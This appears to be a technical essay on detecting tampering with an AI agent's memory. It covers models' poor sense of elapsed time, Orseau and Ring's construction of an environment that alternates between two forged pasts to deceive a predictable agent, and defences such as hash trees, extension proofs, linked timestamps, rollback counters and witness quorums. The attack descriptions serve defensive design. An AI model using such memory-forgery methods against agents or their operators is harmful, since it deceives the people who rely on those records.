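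Without a clock, models are bad at estimating how long they have been working. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long a task had taken immediately after they finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8, and 30 seconds for multi-step jobs that took ten minutes. Newer models look much more accurate in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests when the transcript is intact. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, but by 5.38 after the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to the time. The factor rose to about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A tool that reported elapsed time made the estimates almost exact.

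The good results on intact transcripts don't help with checking a memory, because the timestamps are part of the memory being checked. An intruder who deletes 500 pairs also deletes their timestamps, and can rewrite the remaining ones. The clock tool helps if the intruder can't access it.

The agent must also notice when the clock and its memory disagree. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, created a similar conflict by showing models two replies and asking which had taken longer to generate. The timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, and the prompt also stated both lengths. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters followed the timestamps in only 13% and 16% of cases, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so in 99%. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, put a timestamp on every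 message and tested whether models looked up information again when people thought it might be out of date. No model scored above 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later models may well do better at both tasks, but there is little reason to rely on them for this, because comparing a counter with the number of stored pairs takes one line of ordinary code. Li and colleagues also recommend that checks involving time run outside the model and get the time through a channel the model can't override.

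### Why a forger now has to predict the agent

Suppose the agent has solved these problems and has a perfect count of its interactions. This rules out cutting and regrowing its memory, because each memory must be one pair longer than the last. The agent therefore responds to only one history of each length.

Suppose the current memory has $t-1$ pairs, and the forger wants the next memory to record a different past. The first $t-1$ pairs of the new memory form a history that the agent has never seen. To pass the replay, the $t$-th pair must contain the action the agent would have chosen after that history, and the forger has had no chance to observe that action. The forger must therefore correctly predict the agent's behaviour at least once for every undetected modification.

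Whether an agent can be deceived indefinitely therefore depends on how predictable it is. Orseau and Ring examine three ideal agents with different goals, using definitions from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). A reward-seeking agent, such as AIXI, maximises the reward contained in its observations. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. For each agent, they offer a "statement" backed by "arguments", which is weaker than a theorem with a proof.

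### Alternating between two false pasts

They first state that some environment can modify a prediction-seeking agent's memory infinitely often and still pass both the replay and count checks. They construct it from two honest environments, one that always returns the observation 0 and one that always returns 1.

In each of these, the agent soon learns to predict perfectly. The number of errors it makes is less than the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces its output. Once the errors stop, the agent's behaviour is computable, meaning that an ordinary program could reproduce it. Let $T$ be the number of interactions after which this is true in both environments. The deceiving environment works as follows:

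1. For the first $T$ interactions, return 0 every time and keep the memory honestly.
2. After the next interaction, replace the entire memory with the one the agent would have had if every observation had been 1.
3. After the following interaction, replace it with the memory from a past in which every observation was 0.
4. Continue alternating between the two.

If $T$ were 1,000, the memory would develop like this:

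| Interactions so far | Pairs in memory | Every recorded observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 1,002 | 1,002 | 0 |
| 1,003 | 1,003 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The count is right in every row, and every recorded action is one the agent would have taken given the recorded past. By interaction 2,000, the environment has replaced the whole recorded past 1,000 times. Even the newest recorded action may be false. For example, at interaction 1,001 the agent responds to a past full of 0s, but its memory then shows how it would have responded to a past full of 1s.

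The environment can do this with a finite program that stores the agent's first $T$ actions in each past as a list and computes the later ones by rule. But the agent is incomputable, so nobody could obtain the list by running it. The construction proves that a suitable environment exists, which rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to build one.

The same alternation works on a reward-seeking agent, because in some environments the agent eventually stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. Ring and Orseau give an example with a related agent that values only the survival of its own code. The environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0. Once the agent thinks this rule is likely enough, it never chooses 0 again, so it would not find out if the rule changed.

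A designer could make the reward-seeking agent keep exploring. Orseau and Ring reply that it must still collect rewards for a growing share of the time, so in some environments it will follow a computable strategy at most steps. Their argument then holds only if the environment can also predict which steps those are. They do not rule out that exploring at unpredictable moments might defeat the alternation.

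### An agent that can't be predicted forever

Orseau and Ring reach the opposite conclusion for the knowledge-seeking agent. This agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight it initially gave to the environments that fit its history $h$. It therefore gains utility whenever an observation rules out environments. With four equally likely environments, an observation that eliminates two of them lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 1/2.

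They claim that an environment can modify this agent's memory only finitely many times while passing both the replay and the count. Suppose someone could always predict the agent's actions and knew, for example, that it would pull the left of two levers every time. Then there is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one when the agent pulls left and differently when it pulls right. Because the agent never pulls right, it never finds out which of the two environments it is in. This contradicts an earlier theorem of Orseau's on how the agent's learning converges. The agent's actions therefore can't be consistently predictable, and a forger who has to keep predicting them will eventually get one wrong.

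Orseau and Ring are right that a modification requires a prediction, as the argument from history lengths showed. But their argument that the agent is unpredictable assumes its memory is intact, and they then apply the conclusion to an agent whose memory is under attack. An environment that rewrites the memory also controls what the agent seems to have learned, and they don't show that the agent would remain unpredictable in that case.

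They acknowledge another gap, which is that an environment might turn the real history into a different consistent one by a systematic rewriting, such as swapping every 0 and 1, without predicting anything in the usual sense. They reply that this swap would fail because it would change the agent's first action, which is always the same. But a swap that affected only the observations would not change the first action. If the agent treated the two observation symbols symmetrically, its later actions would not change either, and the false history would pass the check. Nobody has shown that every such rewriting fails.

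"Finitely many" is also a weak guarantee because it sets no upper limit on the number of modifications. For any number, even a million, some environment contains a list of the agent's actions in two different pasts that is long enough for it to switch between them that many times. A single modification can also replace every entry. If the environment then behaved honestly forever, the agent would keep its false past and neither check would fail.

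### Whether a real program can do the same

The knowledge-seeking agent needs infinite computing time and memory, so nobody can build it. Ring and Orseau argue that incomputable agents are still useful for studying the limits of computable ones, because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy. But the favourable result does not apply to a computable agent, because the argument for it fails if an ordinary program can reproduce, and therefore predict, the agent's choices.

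A powerful enough environment can run any deterministic program that we can run. It can then alternate between two false pasts from the start, whatever the program's goals. Ring and Orseau already consider environments that can read the agent's code. The attack may also need little computation. Whenever the agent responds to one of the pasts, it provides the action needed to extend that past, so the environment has to compute only the action for the other. For a language model with published weights and deterministic outputs, this takes about one extra model call per interaction.

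A program can still be unpredictable if it computes its random choices with a secret key, and a trustworthy count makes up for this method's weakness against cutting and regrowing. Suppose the agent uses the key to pick between two equally good actions at every step. If an intruder changes the observation in entry 400 of a 1,000-pair memory, the replay recomputes the next 600 choices, and they all match the recorded actions with probability $2^{-600}$. Recent entries have much less protection, because a change to entry 999 affects only one later choice, which matches half the time.

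Copies of the agent that share the key must also share the counter. Otherwise a forger could show each copy a different past and collect from them the actions it needs. This attack would work even against the knowledge-seeking agent.

Many agents also have no equally good actions to choose between. The buying agent, for example, has to order when the price is right. Its designer could instead have it attach a reference number to every order and query. The number would be a keyed hash of the agent's history, computed from its memory. If the number is 32 bytes long, the chance of guessing one correctly is $2^{-256}$.

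## Checking that earlier entries have not been changed

If the buying agent attaches a keyed hash of its history to every order and has a trustworthy count, it can detect a change to almost any earlier entry. But it has to reread its whole history to recompute the hash, and anyone who learns the key can forge a hash. An agent with about 40 bytes of storage that an intruder can't write to can avoid both problems.

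Computer scientists call this problem memory checking. Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor posed it in 1991, according to *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* by Dwork, Naor and colleagues.

### A checker between the agent and its store

In the 1991 set-up, a user has a large data store that an adversary controls and a small memory that the adversary can't alter. A program called the checker handles every request to store or retrieve data. It may send extra requests, and it uses the small memory to check the replies. For the buying agent, the policy corresponds to the user, the agent's memory to the large store, and its trusted state to the small memory.

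The checker must pass on correct answers as long as the store behaves honestly. If the store misbehaves, the checker must report a fault or recover the right answer. Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, allow a 5% failure rate on each requirement. They also let the adversary choose the user's requests, which is realistic for an agent, since a supplier can influence which past orders the agent looks up. An error-correcting code is not enough, because the adversary may change any amount of the store and can replace everything with a valid encoding of a different history.

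An online checker has to catch each wrong answer from memory before the agent sees it. An offline checker only has to report, after a run of requests, that at least one answer was wrong, without identifying which. Suppose someone changes a supplier's reply about a part in entry 400 from "out of stock" to "delivered". An online checker stops the agent when the agent reads that entry. If an offline checker reports every evening instead, the agent fails to reorder the part and learns that evening only that something it read during the day was false.

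Offline checking takes less work than online checking. The 1991 design keeps one running fingerprint of everything written to the store and another of everything read back, then reads the entire store at the end to check that the two match. Over a long run, this adds only a constant number of requests per operation. But if the agent performs 1,000 operations on a store of 1,048,576 cells, the final scan alone adds about 1,049 reads per operation. Dwork and colleagues found a design that keeps the average number of added requests per operation constant even for short runs. In *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues combined offline and online checking for use in file systems and databases.

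An offline check might be enough for an agent that can cancel the day's orders, but an agent that makes irreversible payments needs an online check. The usual tools for online checks are hash chains and hash trees.

### Hash chains

A hash chain combines each new entry with a hash of everything before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

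$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i)),$$

starting from a fixed $h_0$. The latest value, $h_n$, is the log head. If someone changes entry 400, then $h_{400}$ changes, and so does every later value up to $h_n$. To avoid this, they would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The agent keeps $h_n$ in its trusted state and updates it after each interaction. The update takes very little computation and doesn't involve the store, so the store can't interfere with it.

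However, checking a single old entry in a hash chain requires a lot of data. To check entry 400 in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the agent needs $h_{399}$ and the hashes of all 1,048,176 later entries, about 33.5 MB. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB. A chain is still a good choice for an agent that rereads its whole history whenever it starts up.

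### Hash trees

A hash tree hashes the entries in pairs, then pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a version for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and note that the method would work for any data. The hash of a single entry $d$ is $H(0 \,\|\, d)$. For a list $D$ of $n > 1$ entries, let $k$ be the largest power of two smaller than $n$. Then

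$$\text{head}(D) = H(1 \,\|\, \text{head}(\text{first } k \text{ entries}) \,\|\, \text{head}(\text{the rest})).$$

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from the hashes of pairs. Without them, a forger could join two hashes from inside the tree and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry.

Because 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, a log of that size has 20 levels of hashing above the entries. The agent keeps the 32-byte log head and a count, for which 8 bytes is ample. To check entry 400, it does the following:

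1. It asks the store for the entry and 20 hashes. These are the hash of entry 399, the hash covering entries 397 and 398, the hash covering entries 393 to 396, and so on, up to a hash that covers the whole second half of the log.
2. It hashes entry 400, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, combines that with the second, and continues until it has used them all.
3. It compares the final value with its log head.

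The 20 hashes take 640 bytes, and a log twice as long would need only one more hash. The agent uses the count of entries to work out the shape of the tree. It uses the entry's number to work out whether each hash goes on the left or the right, so a genuine entry from another position fails the check.

The untrusted store can supply all 20 hashes, because a wrong hash would produce the wrong head. The head does not have to be secret. Naor and Rothblum note that one of the 1991 online designs also needs reliable memory that does not have to be private.

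To add an entry, the agent needs the hashes of the complete subtrees that make up the current log. It can get these from the store and check them against the old head. When the log has exactly 1,048,576 entries, it is a single complete subtree whose hash is the head, so the agent can compute the next head without getting any hashes from the store.

An agent probably looks up recent entries more often than old ones. *The Merkle Mountain Belt* (2025) describes a slightly unbalanced hash tree for this situation, with shorter proofs for recently added items.

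### Proving that one log extends another

The prefix condition requires earlier entries to remain unchanged. An agent that no longer has its old memory can test this condition with a log head instead. If the agent computes every new head itself, the logged history meets the condition automatically. If another program maintains the log, or the agent restarts with only an old head, the agent needs a proof that the condition holds.

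Laurie and colleagues illustrate such a proof with a log that grows from three entries to seven. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the hashes of the first four entries, let $r$ be the hash covering the last three, and write $H(x,y)$ for the hash of a pair. The store sends $g = H(a,b)$, $c$, $d$ and $r$. The agent then checks that

$$H(g, c) = \text{old head} \quad\text{and}\quad H(H(g, H(c,d)), r) = \text{new head}.$$

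Both calculations use the same $g$ and $c$, which together determine the first three entries. Unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash, those entries must be the same in both logs. In Orseau and Ring's notation, the agent has verified that $(m_8)_{<4} = m_4$ without seeing either memory.

The saving is much greater for a long log. If the agent has the head for 1,000,000 entries and the log now holds 1,048,576, the proof takes 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. A hash chain would need a hash for each of the 48,576 new entries. Laurie and colleagues show that a proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 21 here. After a successful check, the agent can discard the old head, because the new one commits to every entry the old one did.

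Once the agent has a head for 1,000 pairs, nobody can delete the newest five, add different ones and prove that the altered memory extends that head.

But an extension proof contains only hashes, so the store could erase the text of entry 400 and still pass, as long as it kept the hash. Crosby and Wallach therefore require both extension proofs and proofs that individual entries are present. The agent has to check each entry it uses.

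### Checking a whole log by sampling

Checking entries at random is a poor way to find one missing entry. If an intruder erases one of 1,048,576 entries and the agent checks 1,000 of them, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of noticing.

Naor and Rothblum describe a way around this that combines a memory checker with an error-correcting code. The agent encodes the log before storing it, so it can rebuild the whole log after losing part of the encoded data. Suppose the code tolerates the loss of 10% of its pieces. An intruder must then damage more than 10% of them to make even one entry unrecoverable, and 100 random checks would all miss that much damage only about 0.003% of the time.

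A hash only detects changes, but the code also lets the agent repair the log. The code works better for finished blocks of entries than for the growing end of the log, because the agent has to update the encoding whenever it adds an entry.

### How much the agent must store and read

Every checker needs some reliable memory. Suppose a deterministic checker's reliable memory were in the same state after 300 entries as after 1,000. An intruder who had saved the store at entry 300 could restore that copy at entry 1,000, and the checker would accept it as it had before. The reliable memory therefore needs a different state for each of the $n$ lengths the log may reach, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million entries. This argument involves only adding entries, so it applies to append-only logs as well as stores that allow overwriting.

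Naor and Rothblum report that Blum and colleagues proved a bound of this order even for offline checkers, and that Gemmell and Naor later found the exact order, $\log n + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a forgery passes. The second term arises because an adversary can guess $s$ secret bits with probability $2^{-s}$. For a million entries and a forgery chance of $2^{-128}$, the formula gives about 148 bits, ignoring constant factors. The agent keeps 40 bytes, or 320 bits, for a hash tree, so there isn't much storage left to save.

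Naor and Rothblum's main result concerns how much data the checker has to read. Let $s$ be the number of bits in its reliable memory, $q$ the number of bits it reads for each check, and $n$ the number of bits in the stored file. Against an adversary with unlimited computing power, they prove that

$$s \times q = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the file. If each of the 1,048,576 entries takes up 1,024 bits, then $n = 2^{30}$. An agent with 256 bits of reliable memory would have to read about $2^{22}$ bits per check, or 4,096 whole entries, again ignoring constant factors.

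A simple method achieves this trade-off. The checker divides the file into chunks, picks a hash function at random from a suitable family, and keeps the function and a short hash of every chunk in secret memory. To look up an entry, it reads the whole chunk and compares the chunk's hash with the stored one. Because the function is secret, even an adversary with unlimited computing power doesn't know which false chunk would have the right hash. Larger chunks mean fewer hashes to keep but more data to read per lookup. In the example, the agent could balance the two by keeping about 4 KB of hashes and reading about 4 KB of data per lookup.

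The hash tree does far better, with 640 bytes read and 40 kept, but only because real intruders can't find two inputs with the same hash. Naor and Rothblum show that if a checker beats the trade-off by a large enough constant factor, then there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, at least for infinitely many input sizes. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so for now any proof that a short log head is secure must assume that something is hard to compute.

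This trade-off also applies to append-only logs. Naor and Rothblum prove it for the easier problem of storing a file once and later checking that it is still recoverable, which requires no overwriting.

### Logs that never overwrite an entry

For intruders with realistic computing power, it would be useful to know whether an online checker can need fewer than the 20 or so hashes of a hash tree. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, answer this for stores whose contents the user can rewrite. If the checker has $p$ bits of reliable memory and makes $q$ requests to the store per operation, then

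$$p \ge \frac{n}{(\log n)^{O(q)}}.$$

Unless the reliable memory is nearly as large as the store, $q$ must therefore be at least on the order of $\log n / \log\log n$. Choosing locations at random or keeping the reliable memory secret doesn't help. Dwork and colleagues had proved the same bound only for checkers that always visit the same locations for the same request. Both results describe how $q$ grows with $n$. The 2024 proof allows a constant of up to 1,000 in the exponent, which would make the formula rule out nothing for a store of a million cells.

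In the proof, Alice uses a checker to send Bob a message. They start with identical stores full of 0s. Alice overwrites some cells with 1s and sends Bob the checker's new reliable memory, along with the contents of a few cells that the checker reads especially often. Bob then uses the checker to read each cell from his outdated copy. If the checker makes few requests, many of these reads avoid everything Alice changed, so the checker returns answers that are almost always right. Bob would then learn more about Alice's message than she had sent him, which is impossible.

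In an append-only log, by contrast, no position ever has an outdated value. Dwork and colleagues explain that checkers pay the logarithmic cost to stop an adversary from bringing back an older version of the data. An agent that writes each position only once can avoid this cost by storing a keyed hash of each entry and its position beside the entry. It keeps the key and the count in its trusted state. The 2024 bound therefore doesn't carry over to append-only logs. For entry 400 in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the methods compare as follows:

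| Method | Kept in trusted state | Read besides the entry | Must it be secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | log head and count, 40 bytes | 33.5 MB | no |
| Hash tree | log head and count, 40 bytes | 640 bytes | no |
| Keyed hash on each entry | key and count, 40 bytes | 32 bytes | yes, the key |

The keyed hashes are safe only if the agent never uses a position twice. Suppose a crash sets the agent's count back from 1,000 to 990, and the agent then writes ten new entries. Both versions of those ten entries now have valid keyed hashes, and an intruder can choose which version to show. The agent also can't prove anything to an outsider without sharing the key, which would let the outsider forge entries. For most agents, avoiding these problems is probably worth reading 640 bytes.

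The 2024 bound does apply to an agent's working memory of summaries and notes, which the agent rewrites all the time. For a memory of $n$ cells, the scheme by Dwork and colleagues lets a designer choose a base $d$, so that one kind of operation takes about $\log_d n$ requests and the other about $d \log_d n$. With $d = 32$ and 1,048,576 cells, that is roughly 4 requests per read and 128 per write, which would suit an agent that consults its notes much more often than it changes them. Boyle and colleagues show that this trade-off can't go much further, because if the number of requests per read stays constant, the number per write must grow as a power of $n$.

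### Encrypting the history

All these methods require the agent to write something down, and Orseau and Ring object to encrypting a history for this reason. They give an example of an environment in which the agent can't write to its memory: it records the history accurately and returns the observation 0 at every step.

An honest record includes the agent's actions, so the agent can write to its memory by choosing what to do. With two possible actions it can write one bit per step, so it could record a 32-byte keyed hash in 256 steps, but it could not use those actions for anything else. The buying agent can do this much more easily by adding a reference number to an order. If the environment did not record these numbers, the agent could not verify its memory. It would notice that they were missing, unless the environment returned an empty memory, which looks just like the agent's first step.

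Agents can also write indirectly by leaving marks in their surroundings. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* reports experiments in which agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy. For the buying agent, a supplier's copy of a reference number could be such a mark, if the supplier isn't the one altering the agent's memory.

A more serious difficulty in Orseau and Ring's model is that the agent has nowhere safe to keep anything that changes. Its code is fixed, so it can contain a secret key. But a log head or a count changes at every step and would have to be in the memory that the environment replaces. With only a key, the agent can recognise a history it once authenticated but can't tell whether it is the latest one. A trustworthy clock would solve this by supplying the count.

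Orseau and Ring are right that encryption gives no universal guarantee. Their model also includes every computable environment, and some of these have programs that contain the agent's key, so no cryptographic method can work in all of them. A designer who only needs to keep out intruders without the key does not need a universal guarantee.

Encryption is also the wrong tool for detecting changes, because its purpose is to hide data. With some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted text changes the same bit of the decrypted text, so an intruder who knows that an encrypted quote is for £12 could change it to £11 without the key. The agent should use a hash tree or keyed hashes to detect changes, and add encryption if its history also needs to stay private.

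### What a matching log head proves

A matching log head proves that an entry is the same as when the agent recorded the head. If the agent updates the head only once every 100 interactions, an intruder can change any entry added since the last update, and the next head will match the false version. Updating after every interaction leaves an intruder only the short time between an observation's arrival and its hashing to change it undetected.

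The check doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written, so the false "confirmed" in entry 700 will pass every time. The hash tree makes it harder to edit the error without detection, so the agent should add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

Someone who takes over the program that writes the log can also produce valid heads for false entries. Crosby and Wallach discuss a logger that records entries correctly until it fails, where the aim is to protect everything it recorded before the failure. If an intruder takes over the buying agent's program at interaction 600, they can invent every later entry, but they can't rewrite the first 600 undetected if someone else holds the head from that moment and demands an extension proof.

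An ordinary hash tree can show that an entry is missing, but not whether a user was allowed to delete it. Crosby and Wallach label events with attributes that become part of the hashes. A log server can then delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. For the buying agent, the rule might let the server delete price queries after a year but never delete orders.

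## Detecting old, split or late records

An agent that has kept its log head safe can reject any log that doesn't match it. But agents stop and restart, so the head has to be stored between runs. If the buying agent keeps it on the same disk as the log, an intruder who restores an old copy of the disk restores the old head too, and the two match. Version numbers and dates inside the memory don't help. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same untrusted copy then holds both the disputed memory and the fields that certify it.

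A log can pass every hash check and still be the wrong log. In a *rollback*, someone replaces the current log with an older, genuine version. For example, if a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder restores the copy made at entry 900, the agent might reorder parts because the record of buying them is gone. A separate counter that only goes up exposes the rollback, because it still reads 1,000 when the log has only 900 entries.

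In a *fork*, one log has two different continuations, and each party sees only one of them. The purchasing department might see a log in which entry 950 is an order, while the auditors see one in which it is a price query. Both logs are intact and have 1,000 entries, so neither side can detect the fork by checking its own log's hashes or counting its entries. They can detect it only if they compare log heads or rely on a common witness.

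In *late writing*, someone creates a record of the past after the event. Suppose that in March a supplier disputes an order from January, and the company that runs the agent then uses the agent's own program and keys to generate a new log for January. The company can't get a January timestamp for this log from an honest outsider, because no outsider saw its head in January.

### Linking timestamps together

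The simplest timestamp comes from a service that adds the date to a log head and signs the result. But the service might agree to sign a false date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes linking each customer's certificate to the one before it, to prevent even a dishonest service from doing this.

Let $y_n$ be the hash in the $n$-th request, $id_n$ the number of the customer who sent it, and $t_n$ the time. The service signs the certificate

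$$C_n = (n,\, t_n,\, id_n,\, y_n,\, L_n), \quad\text{where}\quad L_n = (t_{n-1},\, id_{n-1},\, y_{n-1},\, H(L_{n-1})).$$

The linking information $L_n$ contains the details of the previous request and a hash of that request's linking information, so every certificate depends on all earlier ones. When the next request arrives, the service sends the customer the identity of the next requester.

Suppose the buying agent's log head was request 5,000. Anyone who doubts the date can ask customer 5,001 for their certificate and check that it contains the agent's hash, then continue to customer 5,002, or work backwards from customer 4,999. The service can't backdate the hash, because customers from the earlier time already hold certificates that don't contain it. It can't postdate the hash either, because the certificate would have to include requests the service hasn't received yet.

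A forger's remaining option is to invent a chain of customers so long that even the most suspicious challenger gives up checking it. Publishing a hash regularly makes this much harder, because a real chain must soon reach a published value. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

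*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) made publication cheaper by combining many customers' hashes in a hash tree and printing only the top hash in a newspaper. Each customer keeps only the few hashes needed to prove that its own hash was included. A newspaper is a good outside record because libraries in many places keep copies, and a forger would have to alter them all.

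### Signed timestamps on the internet

The internet standard for timestamps, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, leaves out the links and relies on a trusted authority. It is still the basis for newer work, such as the format that Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, in *RFC 9921*, define for carrying these timestamps in other signed messages. The exchange has three steps:

1. The agent sends the authority its log head and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
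2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, then signs these together with the log head and the nonce.
3. The agent checks the signature and makes sure that the log head and nonce are the ones it sent.

The nonce stops an intruder from passing off an old reply as a new one, even if the agent has no clock. An intruder can still delay a new reply, so Adams and colleagues advise treating a slow reply as suspect.

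These timestamps are a poor way to order events. If an authority's times are accurate to within one second, two timestamps show which log came first only if they are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees the order. The agent's own hash chain gives the order of its entries without relying on timestamps.

The authority's private key is also a single point of failure. Anyone who steals it can sign any date they like, so nobody can trust any timestamp made with that key, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest getting timestamps from two authorities, or having the authority keep a list of everything it has signed. Haber and Stornetta remark that the linked scheme's limits on dates don't depend on signatures, so a stolen key does less damage there.

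Even without a theft, signatures and hash functions become easier to break over the years. An agent that needs to prove the age of its log for a long time should get a new timestamp before the old method fails, and it has to submit the log and the old certificate together. Bayer and colleagues correct a mistake in the 1991 paper, which proposed stamping only the certificate again. If someone finds a way to make two documents with the same hash, the certificate no longer shows which document it was for.

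### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows that a log existed by a given time, but not that it was the only log. Under the 2001 standard, the timestamping authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and must not name the requester in the timestamp. A company could therefore get one timestamp in January for a log that contains a certain order and another for a log that doesn't, and in March present whichever log suits it.

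Haber and Stornetta reply that people rarely know in advance which of their documents they will want to change. This is a fair point about most business records, but a forger who has some idea of what will matter can prepare with little work. Twenty yes-or-no details give 1,048,576 versions of the log. The forger can put the heads of all of them into one hash tree, timestamp only the top, and later prove that any version existed in January.

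A timestamp doesn't show that the log is complete. If someone removes the last ten entries before the agent sends its log head to the timestamping authority, the authority will sign the head of the shorter log.

A timestamp also sets only a latest possible date. Haber and Stornetta note that an author may write a document long before having it stamped, so a timestamp is generally evidence only against back-dating. Bayer and colleagues explain that we can show a document was written *after* a given moment only if it reports an event that nobody could have predicted. The buying agent could copy a newly published hash into entry 901 at nine o'clock and get a timestamp for its log head at ten. This would show that someone completed entry 901 between nine and ten, though they could have drafted the rest of it earlier.

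### Raising a counter before or after saving

A rollback counter is usually a small device, or part of a processor, holding a number that software can raise but never lower. When the agent restarts, it compares the counter with the number of entries in its log. But saving the log and raising the counter are separate steps, and the computer may crash between them.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 entries and has just completed interaction 1,001. If it raises the counter before adding the new entry, a crash between the two steps leaves the counter at 1,001 and the log at 1,000 entries. As with the counter of interactions, a check that requires the two to match then rejects a log that nobody has altered, and a check that accepts a gap of one lets an intruder delete an entry undetected.

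If the agent saves the log first, a crash before it raises the counter leaves 1,001 entries and a counter at 1,000. The agent can recover by accepting a log that is one entry ahead and raising the counter to match. But the old log of 1,000 entries also matches the counter, so an intruder who restores it can make the agent repeat interaction 1,001 with no memory of the first time. If that interaction was an order, the agent orders twice, and the intruder can do this again each time they manage to crash the computer between the two updates.

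| Order of steps | After a crash in between | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the counter, then save | counter 1,001, log 1,000 | a strict check stops an honest agent |
| Save, then raise the counter | counter 1,000, log 1,001 | an intruder can make the agent repeat its last action |

For an agent that spends money, stopping is usually the better way to fail. But a designer can avoid most of the problem by having the agent log each action before taking it. The agent saves an entry for the order it plans to place, raises the counter, and then sends the order. If the computer crashes before the counter goes up, the agent hasn't ordered anything and can safely start the step again. If it crashes after that, the log and the counter agree, but the agent doesn't know whether the order went out. It can ask the supplier, or resend the order with the same reference number so that the supplier can ignore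 a duplicate.

The device that keeps the counter should store the log head as well as the number. Otherwise an intruder could force several crashes before the counter goes up, collect several genuine versions of entry 1,001, and later swap one for another. A number alone also doesn't expose forks, but a device that signs only one log head for each number prevents them, as long as everyone who relies on the log requires the device's signature.

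### How many witnesses must be honest

A dishonest operator could fork a public log of website certificates by showing a browser a version that contains a fraudulent certificate and showing the website's owner a version without it. Both would receive valid proofs, but against different log heads. If they compare heads and find two different ones that the operator signed for the same number of entries, they have proof that the operator forked the log.

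An agent may act on a false log before anyone compares heads. Witnesses can prevent the fork. Each witness stores the last log head it signed and signs a new one only if it receives a proof that the new log extends the old one. The agent and everyone else who relies on the log accept only heads signed by enough witnesses.

Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, $f$ of them may be dishonest, and a log head needs $t$ signatures. To pass off both branches of a fork, someone needs $t$ signatures for each. Any two groups of $t$ witnesses have at least $2t - n$ members in common. If this number is greater than $f$, at least one honest witness would have to sign both branches, which it will refuse to do. The requirement is therefore

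$$t > \frac{n+f}{2}.$$

With four witnesses, one of them dishonest, a head needs three signatures. If it needed only two, an intruder could fork the record by showing one branch to two witnesses and the other branch to the remaining two, even if all four were honest.

The strictest rule requires every witness to sign. One honest witness is then enough to prevent a fork, but any witness that is offline or refuses to sign can stop the agent from anchoring anything. To keep anchoring while $f$ witnesses refuse to sign, the agent needs $n > 3f$ witnesses in total, so four witnesses can tolerate one bad witness and ten can tolerate three. A witness that loses its data and restarts from an old copy counts as dishonest here, because it may sign a second branch if it has lost its record of the first.

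Haber and Stornetta also describe a scheme with witnesses, but it guards against false dates and does not detect forks. A random-looking calculation on the document's hash selects $k$ customers, who must sign it with the current time. One honest customer among them is enough to stop a false date, so a forger has to find a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of customers are dishonest, this takes about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ attempts, or $2^{128}$ if half of them are dishonest and $k = 128$. But two branches of a fork have different hashes, so they usually go to different customers, who have no reason to compare them. To detect forks, the witnesses have to be a fixed group that sees every log head.

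### Checking the log at a restart

The buying agent can combine these devices when it starts up. It must get the witnesses' public keys, the number of signatures required, and access to its counter from somewhere the intruder can't write.

1. **Fetch the latest witnessed head.** The agent sends the witnesses a nonce, and each returns the newest head it has signed, the number of entries and the nonce, all under its signature. The agent waits for as many replies as a head needs signatures, then takes the longest log's head. By the same overlap argument, at least one reply comes from an honest witness that signed the latest anchored head. A dishonest witness can make the agent stop by inventing a longer log, but can't make it accept an old one.
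2. **Compare the counter.** If the stored log has fewer entries than the counter or the witnessed head requires, it is an old copy or has lost entries.
3. **Verify the extension.** The stored log must extend the witnessed head, or match it if the lengths are equal. A failure means that someone has changed an earlier entry or substituted another branch.
4. **Verify the entries.** The agent recomputes the hashes from the entries themselves, since an extension proof covers only hashes.
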